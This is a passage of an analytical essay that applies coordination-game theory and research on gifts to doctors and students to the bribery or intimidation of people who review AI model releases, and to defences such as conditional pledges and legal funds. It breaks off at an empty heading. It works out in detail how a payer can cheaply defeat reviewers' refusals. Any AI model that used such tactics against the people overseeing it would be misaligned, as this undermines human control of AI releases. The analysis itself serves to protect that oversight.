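Let *B* be $100,000 and *c* be $30,000, with no payment yet. A refuser gains $70,000 if enough others refuse and loses $30,000 if they don't. When everyone knows these figures, there are two equilibria. Either everyone refuses or everyone goes along, because each person expects the others to do the same. Both equilibria remain if a payment of $5,000 is added.

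Under these conditions, if a refusal needs 66 of 100 people to succeed, the payer has to buy 35 of them outright to be certain of stopping it, because at most 65 can then refuse. Each of the 35 wants more than the $70,000 she expects from a successful refusal, so he spends about $2.45 million. The other 65 then comply without being paid.

The answer changes if people are slightly unsure how many refusals are needed. In a *global game*, each person has a close but inexact estimate of *k* and doesn't know whether her colleagues' estimates are higher or lower than hers. Sákovics and Steiner (2012) show in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* that this uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium.

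Suppose everyone refuses if her estimate of *k* is below some cutoff, and consider the marginal person, whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. The people who refuse are those with lower estimates than hers. She has no idea where she ranks, so she treats every share of refusers, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that at least a share *k* refuses is therefore 1 − *k*. Refusing is worth *B*(1 − *k*) − *c* to her on average, so she refuses only if

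*B*(1 − *k*) ≥ *c* + *t*.

With no payment, the cutoff is *k* = 0.70, the only value at which the person right at the cutoff has no reason to change her mind. She sees a 30 percent chance of success, worth $30,000, which equals what refusing costs her. If people used a cutoff of 0.90, she would see only a 10 percent chance, worth $10,000, and would not refuse. If they used 0.50, she would see an even chance, worth $50,000, and people with slightly higher estimates would want to refuse too.

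Paying each person $5,000 lowers the cutoff to 0.65. The group that needed 66 refusals now goes along, and the payer spends $500,000 on all 100 people instead of $2.45 million on 35. He pays less because each person worries that the money will sway the others.

The payment changes the outcome only for groups near the boundary. A group that needs half its members to refuse would still refuse unless the payer offered each person more than $20,000. A group that needs 80 percent would have gone along without any money. If groups' values of *k* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the $5,000 would change the outcome in one group out of 20.

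A threat has the same effect as a payment. If the head of the company raises the cost of refusing by $5,000, the cutoff also falls to 0.65.

By the same reasoning, the marginal reviewer on a panel of five considers every number of refusing colleagues from zero to four equally likely. The table uses the same *B* and *c*.

| Refusals needed to stop the release | Chance that enough colleagues refuse | Payment per reviewer above which refusal fails |
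|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $70,000 |
| 2 | 80% | $50,000 |
| 3 | 60% | $30,000 |
| 4 | 40% | $10,000 |
| 5 | 20% | $0 |

A rule that lets one reviewer stop a release protects the panel here too, because she need not worry about her colleagues at all.

### When everyone shares the benefit

Stopping a dangerous release makes everyone safer, including those who went along with it, but we have so far assumed that only people who refuse gain from a successful refusal. The shared benefit gives a person no selfish reason to refuse, unless the group is so small that her refusal might decide the outcome. Sákovics and Steiner allow for this by counting as *B* only the extra benefit that people who refuse get from a successful refusal, compared with everyone else.

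If half of the $100,000 reaches everybody, only $50,000 depends on refusing. The cutoff then falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and a payment of $5,000 lowers it to 0.30, twice as large a drop as before. If more than $70,000 reaches everybody, self-interest alone can't sustain a refusal in a large group.

This makes it harder to rely on overseers' fear of the release itself. *B* includes only what refusers alone receive, such as a better reputation once they are proved right. If a dangerous model would harm every reviewer by $1 million however she voted, that harm doesn't count towards *B*. Refusing also spares a reviewer the personal consequences of having approved something dangerous. She gets that benefit even if the refusal fails, so it works like a reduction in *c*.

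### Whom the payer would target

Overseers differ in how much their refusal affects the outcome and in how much they gain if the refusal succeeds. Sákovics and Steiner asked whom a planner should pay to make a joint project succeed as cheaply as possible. They concluded that the planner should pay people who have a large effect on others but little personal stake in what the others do.

Shopping centres seem to follow this advice. Their owners give large rent discounts to well-known department stores, which attract customers to the smaller shops but do not depend much on those shops. The smaller shops need less encouragement to rent space because they want the department stores' customers.

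The same formula shows whom a payer should target to break up a refusal. Let *w* be how much a person's refusal counts, with an average of 1. The refusal survives as long as *k* is no more than 1 minus the group's average of *w*(*c* + *t*)/*B*. Each dollar therefore weakens the refusal most when it goes to people with a high *w* and a low *B*.

Suppose half of an AI company's safety staff are well-known researchers and the rest are junior. A senior researcher's refusal counts three times as much as a junior person's (a *w* of 1.5 against 0.5). Senior researchers gain only $50,000 from a successful refusal, perhaps because their reputations are already secure, while junior staff gain $100,000. Refusing costs everyone $30,000. The refusal holds for *k* up to 0.475. Paying each junior person $10,000 lowers that limit to 0.45, while paying each senior researcher $10,000 lowers it to 0.325. Paying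 the senior researchers makes them less willing to refuse, which makes the junior staff less willing too.

Sákovics and Steiner show that paying the people who are already close to going along is not generally best, because those left unpaid may be the ones who care least about what the others do. Better information doesn't make someone a better target either. Their analysis assumes that no single person is a large part of the group, so it is only a rough guide to a panel of five. Guimaraes and Jardanovski (2022) consider decisions spread over time in *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?* and find that the best payment does not depend on how often each kind of person gets to decide.

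Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, concludes instead that the planner should pay everyone a little. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose there are two reviewers and a refusal works only if both take part, with *B* at $100,000 and *c* at $30,000 as before. Each thinks there is an even chance that the other will refuse, so refusing is worth $20,000 to her. A payer can stop them by offering each slightly more than that, or about $40,000 in total. If he ignored their doubts about each other, he would think he had to pay one of them $70,000.

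Heijmans attributes the disagreement to what the planner knows when she sets the payments. In his analysis she does not yet know which outcome she will want, whereas Sákovics and Steiner's planner does. A company head who wants to release a particular model is like Sákovics and Steiner's planner. When he sets salaries and share grants years ahead, without knowing which models staff will object to, he is closer to Heijmans's planner.

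Small payments work in Heijmans's game because everyone knows about them. Paying one person makes the other less willing to refuse, which in turn makes the first even less willing to refuse. A secret bribe lacks this effect, unlike an openly announced bonus. The payer also doesn't have to single anyone out, because when uncertainty is small, a scheme that treats everyone equally can cost nearly as little as the best unequal one (Heijmans, 2024, *Equity and Efficiency*).

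### One dismissal for a whole group

The payer can also punish. Jehiel and Leduc (2025) show in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* that being able to punish one person can be enough to deter a whole population. In their game, activists get chances to speak out at random times, and a government gets chances to punish someone who already has. The government does not know who spoke first, so it picks at random from those who have spoken out.

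Suppose an AI company's staff decide one after another whether to refuse. Joining a large refusal is worth $70,000 to each person, being dismissed would cost them $200,000, and refusing is pointless unless at least one other person also refuses. The head of the company can dismiss only one person, but he can do so before the next person decides.

If two people have already refused, a third who refuses has a one-in-three chance of being dismissed. Her expected loss is about $67,000, which is low enough that she refuses too. The head can't prevent more refusals after the first two, so he has no reason to hold back the one dismissal he can make.

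The second person can foresee this. If she refuses, she and the first refuser each have an even chance of dismissal, which would cost her $100,000 on average. She therefore goes along. The first person knows that nobody will join her, so she goes along too, and the head dismisses nobody.

If the payer is slow to act, many people can refuse before he does, which lowers the risk to each of them. Jehiel and Leduc show that everyone refuses if he is slow enough and people get their chances to refuse quickly enough.

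A harsher punishment can be less effective. If dismissal came with a lawsuit and cost $1 million, a person would fear it even when 13 others had already refused. The head would then prefer to save his only punishment, since using it on an early refuser would free everyone else to refuse. People can work this out, so as many as 13 might refuse without believing that he would punish them. Jehiel and Leduc compare this to threatening a nuclear strike over a small offence.

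The head can avoid this problem if he knows who refused first and can commit to dismissing that person. Nobody then wants to be first, even if he is slow to react. But a few people who do not fear dismissal can defeat this plan. He has to dismiss each of them to keep his word, and once he has dismissed as many people as he can, the others are free to refuse. If he can tell who is fearless, he can exempt them and threaten only the rest.

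The result also depends on people acting one at a time. If 100 people refuse at the same moment, the head can dismiss only some of them, so each runs a small risk. With a gain of $70,000 and a loss of $200,000, universal refusal remains an equilibrium unless he can dismiss more than 35 people. Losing 36 experienced people out of 100 would badly damage the company's work, while losing one would barely affect it. An open letter published with all its signatures at once gives staff some of this protection.

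### Tests in the laboratory

Laboratory evidence supports part of this theory. Sákovics and Steiner cite many experiments in which people tended to choose the *risk-dominant* outcome, the one that requires less optimism about what others will do. The global game predicts the same choice for two people.

But *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which applies the theory to coups, notes less favourable results. Heinemann (2024) found only limited support for the theory's predictions. Helland and colleagues (2021) found that people's choices often fitted a simpler account, in which each person thinks only a step or two ahead about what others will do.

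Small payments will work less well than the global game predicts if many overseers assume that their colleagues choose at random. An overseer who assumes this expects about half of a large group to refuse. She will refuse if slightly less than half is enough and go along if slightly more is needed. Either way she feels sure of the result, so an extra $5,000 does not change her mind.

*Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure* (Heijmans and Suetens) tested two ways of paying people to coordinate. One gave some participants enough to join whatever the others did, so that the rest would follow. The other spread the money to make joining the risk-dominant choice, meaning the better bet for someone unsure what the others would do. In theory the cheapest schemes of both kinds cost the same, but spreading the money produced more coordination or achieved it for less money. These payments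 encouraged people to act together, whereas a payer facing overseers wants to keep them from doing so. If the result carries over, modest benefits for everyone could prevent a refusal more effectively than large bribes to a few.

### Pledges and other remedies

Overseers can protect themselves with a *conditional pledge*, a promise to refuse that takes effect only once enough people have signed it. If too few sign, nobody has to refuse, so nobody suffers the consequences of a failed attempt.

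With *B* at $100,000 and *c* at $30,000, a person who signs gets $70,000 if the pledge takes effect. If it doesn't, she goes along and keeps the payer's $5,000. Signing is therefore never worse for her than not signing, even if she is pessimistic about her colleagues. The payer can no longer exploit people's doubts about each other and would have to offer more than $70,000 to make someone regret signing.

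This works only if signing is safe. If the head of the company can see the list as it grows, he can punish the first person on it, as in Jehiel and Leduc's game. Someone he can't pressure should therefore hold the signatures and reveal them all at once, once the required number of people have signed.

The required number of signatures is hard to choose. If the pledge needs 60 and only 60 people are willing, the payer can defeat it by bribing one of them. If it takes effect at 30 but stopping the release requires 60 refusals, those 30 may refuse without stopping it. It is safest to require as many signatures as the refusal needs, and to start only when clearly more people than that seem willing. The extra people also protect the pledge after it takes effect, when the payer may offer signers money to break it.

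If stopping the release helps signers and non-signers equally, each person would still prefer that others sign a pledge rather than sign it themselves. If the pledge took effect only when everyone signed, no one could leave the signing to others, but any one person could block it.

An outside organisation, such as a legal fund, could also reduce the cost of refusing. If it covered $20,000 of the $30,000, the cutoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, or to 0.85 if the payer offered $5,000. The fund would have to pay everyone who refused, including those whose refusal succeeded.

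The fund could do better by insuring people only against failure. Suppose it promised each refuser $30,000 if too few colleagues joined her. She would then lose nothing if the refusal failed, and the cutoff would be about 0.93 even with the payer's $5,000 on offer. Below that cutoff the refusal succeeds, and the fund owes nothing. This uses the logic of the pivotal offer against the payer. The fund would still need about $3 million in reserve to make the promise credible to 100 people, and it would have to avoid encouraging them to block safe releases.

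## How divided loyalties change the price

Overseers may have taken sides before the payer offers them anything. Some may want a release and approve it for free, while others would refuse any sum. Loyalties are *polarised* when most of a group belongs to one of these two camps. Polarisation can make a panel more expensive to buy or much cheaper, depending on how many members are undecided and whether the payer needs all of them.

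### Nine reviewers in two camps

Suppose a release needs five approvals from nine reviewers. If four firmly support the head of the company, he needs only one more vote. If five firmly oppose him, no offer he can afford will work, because at most four will approve.

Between these extremes, the price depends on the waverers. Suppose the release would cost each of them $100,000. The table compares flat fees for an approval with the pivotal offers Dal Bó described.

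| Firm supporters | Firm opponents | Waverers | Waverers he needs | Price with flat fees | Price with pivotal offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 | $500,000 | Almost nothing |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | $200,000 | Almost nothing |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | $100,000 | Almost nothing |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

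Each extra supporter saves the head $100,000 under flat fees, but under pivotal offers the number of opponents matters more. With three firm opponents, he still has at least one more waverer than he needs, so he never has to pay what he promises. With a fourth, he needs every waverer. Each is then pivotal, as if the panel had a unanimity rule, and wants to be paid her full loss. A lone waverer may get more than $100,000, since the head has nobody else to buy from.

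The head may therefore gain more by replacing one opponent than by bribing anyone. If a panel has four supporters and four firm opponents, and a waverer replaces one of the opponents after she resigns, the price of bribing the panel falls from $100,000 to almost nothing. If the most worried reviewers are also the firmest, departures like those leogao described at OpenAI could make a panel cheaper to bribe even if management did nothing to cause them.

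### When people care more about their side

People can also become more divided without changing their views, if they start to care more about acting on them. *Political salience and regime resilience* (Huck, Humphreys and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2023) studies how this affects attacks on political regimes, such as an attempt to overthrow a democracy. Each citizen either joins the attack or defends the regime, and the winners punish those who took the other side.

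The paper does not discuss auditors or companies, but its model can be applied to them by treating the safety check as the regime. Overseers who go along with the payer attack the check, and those who hold out defend it. A person goes along if

*σε* + (1 − *σ*)[*pA* − (1 − *p*)*D*] > 0.

Here *ε* is how much she likes siding with the payer for its own sake, and is negative if she would rather hold out. The chance that the payer wins, *p*, rises with the share of people who go along. *A* is the penalty for having opposed him if he wins, such as losing a job or a contract. *D* is the penalty for having joined him if he loses, such as a ban from the profession. *Salience*, *σ*, is the weight she gives her own views relative to these penalties, from 0 if she considers only the penalties to 1 if she considers only her views.

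In the paper's main illustration, *ε* is spread evenly between −1 and 0.5, so a third of the people favour the attack. The chance of success equals the share who join. If one unit is $100,000, *A* is 1 and *D* is 0.25, an overseer loses $100,000 for opposing a payer who wins, but only $25,000 for joining one who loses. The table shows the stable outcomes the formula gives for these penalties, and for a larger *D* of $100,000.

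| Salience | Penalty for joining a failed attack: $25,000 | Penalty for joining a failed attack: $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (low) | All hold out, or all go along | All hold out, or all go along |
| 0.4 (middling) | All go along | All hold out, or all go along |
| 0.6 (middling) | 50% go along | All hold out |
| 0.8 (high) | 37% go along | 25% go along |

When salience is low, people mostly want to be on the winning side, so either everyone holds out or everyone goes along. With the weak penalty, an honest group is easy to tip, because everyone ends up going along once they believe that more than 14 percent of their colleagues will.

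At a salience of 0.4, the weak penalty no longer deters the payer's keenest supporters. Siding with him is worth up to $50,000 to them, weighted to $20,000, while the $25,000 penalty is weighted to $15,000. About 8 percent of the group would go along even if they expected to be alone. Their support makes the payer more likely to win, which brings the share to 19 percent, then 32, 48, 68 and 94 percent, and finally to everyone. Two-thirds of these people would have preferred to hold out but go along to avoid the winners' penalties, which Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Huck and Humphreys (2025) call *bandwagoning* in *Political salience and regime resilience*, a revised version of the paper.

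When salience is high, the strongest opponents hold out no matter what they lose by it. The group splits roughly according to its members' real views, and the payer might win or lose.

The stronger penalty reverses the effect of caring more. At a salience of 0.2, an honest group tips only if its members expect more than 54 percent of the group to go along. At 0.4, the threshold is 67 percent. At 0.6, holding out is the only equilibrium, because the payer's supporters fear the penalty and his opponents are too committed to join him. In this illustration, rising salience at first weakens an honest group if *A* is more than twice *D* and strengthens it if *A* is less than twice *D*.

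Overseers today probably face the weak version. An employee who objects can lose her salary and shares, while a reviewer who approves a dangerous model may suffer little even if someone else stops the release. A campaign that made everyone at the company care somewhat more about the decision could backfire, because it would also embolden the minority who want the release.

These results are purely theoretical. The model assumes a group so large that no single person affects the outcome. It also gives the payer some chance of winning with any level of support, whereas on a panel of nine with a fixed threshold, four approvals achieve nothing. Unlike the global games in the previous section, the model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's situation, so two outcomes can be possible at once.

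### Why the people in the middle matter

At middling salience, the cascade passes from supporters to mild opponents and then to strong ones, so it can stop early in a group with no mild opponents. Suppose a third of the people have an *ε* of 0.5 and everyone else has −1, with salience at 0.4 and the weak penalty as before. The supporters still go along, but the opponents would follow only if they expected more than 73 percent of the group to go along, and the supporters make up only 33 percent.

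To overcome this resistance with money alone, the payer would have to offer each opponent more than $50,000. He could win over the evenly spread group, which has the same share of supporters, without paying anyone. Stronger feelings can therefore help the payer when many people hold mild views, but a clean split between two camps protects the group from a cascade. The check can still fail despite such a split, because in this model the payer has a one-in-three chance of winning with his supporters alone.

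### Adding a bribe

Huck and colleagues do not include bribes, but a payment to everyone who goes along can be added to their formula. The honest equilibrium survives only while the payer's keenest supporter still prefers to hold out when everyone else does. If money counts in the same way as the penalties, it disappears once the payment exceeds

*D* − 0.5*σ*/(1 − *σ*).

At a salience of 0.2, the necessary payment is $12,500 per person with the weak penalty and $87,500 with the strong one. Raising the penalty by $75,000 therefore raises the payment by the same amount. Once the keenest supporter goes along, the rest follow as before, and the payer owes each of them the full amount. For a group of 100 people, the total with the weak penalty is about $1.25 million.

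He could spend much less if he knew who his supporters were. With the weak penalty, the rest of an honest group goes along once about a seventh of its members do, so he needs to pay only his strongest supporters, at slightly more than $12,500 each. Paying 15 people costs a little under $200,000, and the other 85 join without payment. As with the small payments in Heijmans's game, this works only if the others know about the payments.

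Strong penalties protect a group less well against money than against rumours. When salience rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a rumour must convince people that 67 percent will go along, up from 54 percent. But the payment needed falls from $87,500 to about $67,000, because the keenest supporter needs less encouragement.

Paying supporters can also discourage opponents. In *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, Tyson and Smith model a regime that one group wants to overthrow and another benefits from. The regime survives if its own strength and its supporters' help together outweigh the rebels. When it rewards supporters more generously, they become more likely to help, so each opponent expects rebellion to fail and is less willing to join. Repression frightens opponents, which also reassures supporters.

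If a company behaves similarly, a head who openly rewards loyal staff may quiet the critics without offering them anything. But Tyson and Smith also find that a regime can't secure its supporters just by telling them it is strong. Supporters care what the opponents will do, so the regime has to tell the opponents too.

### Whom political parties pay

Research on elections offers some evidence about whom real payers choose to pay. *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) argues that a party handing out money should rarely spend all of it on changing votes. The party can also pay supporters who would otherwise stay at home, pay opponents not to vote, or persuade people who neither support it nor usually vote to turn out and vote for it.

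Changing a vote is worth twice as much to a party as anything else it can buy from a voter, because the change adds one vote to the party's total and takes one from its rival. But it costs more when the voter disagrees more strongly. If views run from −1 for the rival's position to 1 for the party's own, a voter at −0.1 wants 0.2 to switch and a voter at −0.8 wants 1.6. The party therefore buys the votes of mild opponents. Some stronger opponents who see little point in voting may be cheap to keep at home, and the party leaves the rest alone.

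Gans-Morse and colleagues give the example of a party with $100 and twelve possible recipients. The party does best by spending $50 on two opponents' votes, $30 on getting two supporters to the polls, $10 on keeping an opponent at home, and $10 on bringing in a non-voter who was not inclined to support it. Paying these six people improves its margin by eight votes.

Real parties have used several of these methods. During the 2004 US election, five Democratic Party workers in East St Louis offered poor voters cigarettes, beer, medicine and $5 to $10 to turn out, and a court convicted them. One testified that people would not have come without a reward. Cox and Kousser (1981) studied newspapers in New York State from 1870 to 1916 and found that parties had paid many rural voters to stay home.

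The evidence on which group parties favour is less consistent, even within Argentina. Stokes (2005) used a voter survey there to study how parties buy opponents' votes, but Nichter (2008) argued that the same data fitted payments for supporters' turnout better. Casas (2012), in *Strategic Campaigning with Vote and Turnout Buying*, concluded that an incumbent should concentrate on opposition strongholds, and reported support for this in Argentine polling-booth results and spending on poverty relief. A party that can't tell individual voters apart wastes less money there on people who would have voted for it anyway.

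Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers collect data. Gans-Morse and colleagues point out that surveys often record whether a party gave someone a benefit, but not whether the party wanted her to change her vote, turn out or stay at home.

A company head facing a panel of nine reviewers probably knows their views better than a party knows its voters' views. He can therefore pick out the waverers, and the evidence gives him little reason to spend money on his firmest opponents' votes. He may still have to reward his supporters. Gans-Morse and colleagues cite research suggesting that parties give benefits to loyal voters to stop their loyalty from fading.

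Reviewers who would never approve a release may still be willing to miss the vote. Suppose four reviewers support a release and five oppose it. If the rules require five approvals, an absence has the same effect as a refusal, so the head gains nothing by paying an opponent to stay away. If the rules require only a majority of the votes cast, he can win four to three by persuading two opponents to miss the meeting. A developer could prevent this by requiring approval from a majority of the whole panel, however many reviewers attend.

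## Whether small inducements change judgement

A small bribe may be enough to buy the vote of a reviewer who doubts it will decide a release, because she gives up little by selling it. Separately, some researchers claim that a small gift changes a professional's judgement or makes her feel she owes the giver something. If they are right, a small gift could sway even an overseer who decides alone, and rules that make each vote decisive would not prevent this.

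Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and studies of doctors. In both, one person usually makes the decision, so a small chance of deciding the outcome can't explain the results.

### A gift from a stranger

In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) had students in Munich choose between two products for another student, the client. Each product was a lottery that paid the client one of two equally likely prizes. The decision maker earned a fixed 20 tokens a round for choosing in the client's interest, and the producer of the chosen product earned 16.

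In each round, one producer received an extra token, which he could keep or give to the decision maker. If he gave it away, she received two tokens. He had to decide before he knew how good his product was. The computer matched people anonymously with new partners after every round, and neither the producers nor the client learned what she chose. She therefore had nothing to gain by favouring the giver, and she could learn nothing about his product from his gift.

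Decision makers chose this producer's product 34 percent of the time when gifts were impossible, 68 percent of the time after he gave them a gift, and 21 percent of the time when he could have given the token but kept it.

The 2012 results came from 356 students. The published version used 740, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017), and its effects were somewhat smaller. Malmendier and Schmidt's appendix to that version reports that giving the token raised the giver's share by 29 percentage points, and that keeping it lowered his share by 15. Giving therefore raised his chance of a sale by 44 points compared with keeping the token, a gain worth about 7 tokens to him for a gift that cost him one.

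The effect depended on how much the client would lose. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often people chose the giver's product, compared with rounds in which nobody could give anything.

| Average value of his product to the client | After a gift | After he kept the token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens more than the other | +5 | −35 |
| The same | +39 | −20 |
| 2 tokens less | +37 | −2 |
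| 6 tokens less | +27 | −8 |

The +5 and the −2 could easily be due to chance. A product worth 6 tokens less was plainly the wrong choice, since no sensible client would have wanted it.

Some participants also played extra rounds in which the gap was 16 tokens, with one product paying the client 2 or 4 tokens and the other paying 18 or 20. In these rounds, people who had received a gift chose the giver's product no more often than people whose producer had kept the token. The extra rounds added only 120 choices, so this result is less certain than the others. A small gift may likewise sway an evaluator of AI models when the evidence is balanced but have little effect when a model is obviously dangerous.

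Malmendier and Schmidt explain their results by supposing that a gift creates a bond. At first, the decision maker cares equally about the client and both producers. A gift multiplies the weight she gives to the giver's earnings by some number *k*. Choosing his product then earns him 16 tokens, takes 16 from his rival and costs the client an amount Δ. She does it if

16*k* > 16 + Δ, or *k* > 1 + Δ/16.

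A loss of 6 tokens to the client requires a *k* above 1.375, and a loss of 16 requires a *k* above 2. The same reasoning can apply to a release with no rival. If the developer gains *G* and the public loses *H*, an evaluator who weighs both approves when *kG* is greater than *H*. With a *k* of 2 and a gain of $50 million, she would approve a release that cost the public $80 million, but not one that cost it $500 million. Malmendier and Schmidt designed this model to fit their own results, so those results can't also be used to test it.

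Decision makers were harder to sway when they bought for themselves with their own money at stake, and a gift no longer led them to take a product worth 6 tokens less. An evaluator who would suffer from a release may therefore resist a gift better than one who expects strangers to bear the harm.

### Obligation without self-deception

The gifts worked even though most recipients understood their purpose and effect. In the 2012 experiment, decision makers estimated that they had chosen what the client wanted 64.0 percent of the time, and the true figure was 63.9 percent. Nearly all of them thought the producer had given the token to influence them, and most admitted that it had. Of those who admitted it, 80 percent said they liked the producer better, thought he deserved the sale or felt obliged to buy from him.

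The Munich students mostly knew which product was better and chose the other one, unlike the advisers Moore and colleagues studied, who barely noticed their own self-serving bias. An evaluator who acted like the students would have to sign a report she did not believe, which is harder than choosing anonymously between lotteries. A sense of obligation might more easily affect smaller decisions, such as whether to run one more test or how strongly to word a warning.

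The experiment also suggests that a gift works better when the recipient does not expect it. When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift, the share of producers who gave it rose from about 71 percent to 92 percent, but decision makers then chose the giver's product only 50 percent of the time, down from 68 percent. Decision makers may have come to expect the money and felt less grateful for it. Or some may have resisted because a gift worth nearly a third of their wage looked more like an attempt to buy them. Neither explanation shows that a very large bribe would fail, since even the larger gift was only six tokens.

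If expectations matter, evaluators feel less obliged to a developer that gives every qualified evaluator the same access than to one that grants access as a favour. A developer that refuses access it was free to give may also be judged more harshly, as the producers who kept their token were. That would still distort the evaluator's judgement, but against the developer.

### When only the winner pays

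Another experiment suggests that obligation may not be the main reason gifts work. In *Bribery* (2019), Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen had two people compete for a prize, and each could send money to the referee who picked the winner. When the referee could keep only the winner's money, bribes distorted her decision. When she kept both bribes whoever won, they did not influence her. This suggests that referees were mostly trying to earn more, since those who felt obliged to repay a bribe could have done so in both versions.

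The two experiments may be compatible. Malmendier and Schmidt let only one producer give a gift in each round because two gifts might cancel each other out. That may be what happened when referees kept both bribes, since they owed something to each competitor.

An evaluator usually tests one developer's model at a time and receives no competing offer, so in this respect she is more like the student in Munich. But someone who compares several companies' models, and gets free access from all of them, is closer to a referee who keeps both bribes. The prospect of a job or another contract resembles the version in which only the winner pays, because the evaluator may receive it only if she pleases the developer. These experiments suggest that such a prospect is more dangerous than a benefit she already has and can keep regardless of what she reports.

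### Doctors and free meals

Studies of doctors cover real professionals and far more people, but most can't show cause and effect. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) compared US records of drug companies' payments to doctors with the doctors' prescriptions under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The data covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments related to four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95 percent of the payments and cost less than $20 on average.

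Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it instead of its alternatives, after adjustment for differences such as specialty and the number of prescriptions they wrote. The table gives each drug's odds ratio, which is the odds that a doctor who received one meal would choose the drug, divided by the odds for a doctor who received none. The last column applies that ratio to the drug's average share to show roughly how large the difference is.

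| Drug and main use | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Share implied by that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

Even the largest ratio amounts to less than one extra prescription in a hundred. That could still repay a company well for a $20 meal, but it is far from control over a doctor's decisions. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs even more often. In the Munich experiment, by contrast, the larger gift had less effect.

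DeJong and colleagues warn that these results do not establish cause and effect. Companies may prefer to buy meals for doctors who already like their drugs. This is hard to rule out because the payments ran from August to December 2013 while the prescriptions covered the whole year, so doctors wrote many of the prescriptions before the meals.

### Whom the companies choose to feed

*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* suggests that a simple comparison of paid and unpaid doctors can be misleading. It covered 102,590 physicians, matched so that those who received payments in 2016 resembled those who did not. In 2017, the paid doctors made an average of 57.8 more insulin claims than the others, but their claims had grown by only 2.4 more since 2016. About 96 percent of the gap therefore already existed in 2016, the year of the payments.

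The smaller figure probably understates the payments' effect, since meals early in 2016 could have affected prescriptions later that year, and payments from earlier years may also have contributed. The larger figure probably overstates it, because it includes any preference the doctors already had that led the company to choose them. The true effect could be anywhere between the two.

*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (2026), a systematic review, found eight studies of the number or value of payments. They show the same pattern, with more or larger payments associated with more painkiller prescribing, even when the sums were small. Some studies compared payments in one year with prescriptions in the next, so the payments came first. But the review also acknowledges that companies may still have targeted heavy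 prescribers.

In Washington, DC, doctors who received gifts worth less than $500 a year prescribed drugs costing an average of $114 per claim, compared with $85 for doctors who received none. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* concedes that companies may have sought out doctors who already prescribed expensive drugs, but argues that the gifts would then help keep them doing so. That is possible, though these figures can't show it. Testing it would require comparing similar doctors after a company stopped giving gifts to some of them.

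*Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (2023) cites several studies that went beyond simple comparisons and used methods designed to separate cause from correlation. It says they strongly suggest that payments change prescribing. It adds that most earlier research concerned switching between drugs that work equally well. Such a switch may cost the patient or insurer money but does little medical harm, so it is comparable to the rounds in Munich where the client lost little.

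*Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* (2018) studied 667,278 physicians and found that those who received any industry payment were more likely to prescribe expensive drugs with no clear added benefit. These included combination pills whose main advantage may be convenience. Prescribing such drugs is much less serious than prescribing something the doctor knows to be dangerous.

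*Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (2017), another systematic review, found no significant link between company lunches or dinners and doctors' requests to add the company's drug to a hospital's approved list. Money for research or for attending a symposium was linked to more requests. One study in the review found that doctors prescribed two of a company's drugs about three times as often after an all-expenses-paid trip to a symposium, though they insisted that the trip had not influenced them.

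Doctors seem to see the influence of gifts more readily in other doctors than in themselves. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a survey in which 39 percent of medical residents thought company gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84 percent thought they affected other doctors' prescribing. An AI evaluator's assurance that free credits have not swayed her is therefore weak evidence of whether they have.

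### Small payments that backfire

A small payment can also make people less willing to do what the payer wants. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students offered no reward for correct answers got about 28 right on average. Those offered a tenth of an Israeli shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer got 23, and those offered one or three shekels got about 34.

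Gneezy and Rustichini also studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When some centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have stopped thinking of punctuality as a duty to the staff and started treating extra time as something they could buy.

Both studies put a price on something people had been doing partly out of duty. A head who offered a safety researcher $50 to approve a model would do the same, and might well offend her. The token in Munich was different because nobody tied it to a decision. A payer who wants goodwill therefore has a reason not to say what he expects in return.

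Small rewards for honesty could backfire for the same reason. Paying staff a token sum for each danger they report might discourage people who would have reported it anyway. Staff could also come to see a modest fine for an undeclared gift as a fee for accepting it.

In one version of their experiment, Malmendier and Schmidt let clients offer decision makers a tenth of the profits, and about a quarter of clients did. When they did, a gift no longer persuaded decision makers to choose a product worth 6 tokens less. But when a client chose not to share the profits, decision makers who had received a gift chose that product 67 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent in the original experiment. The increase could be due to chance. If it is real, an audit fund that rewards accuracy should do so by a fixed rule, because evaluators might resent the fund for withholding a bonus it could have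 paid.

### Telling people about the gift

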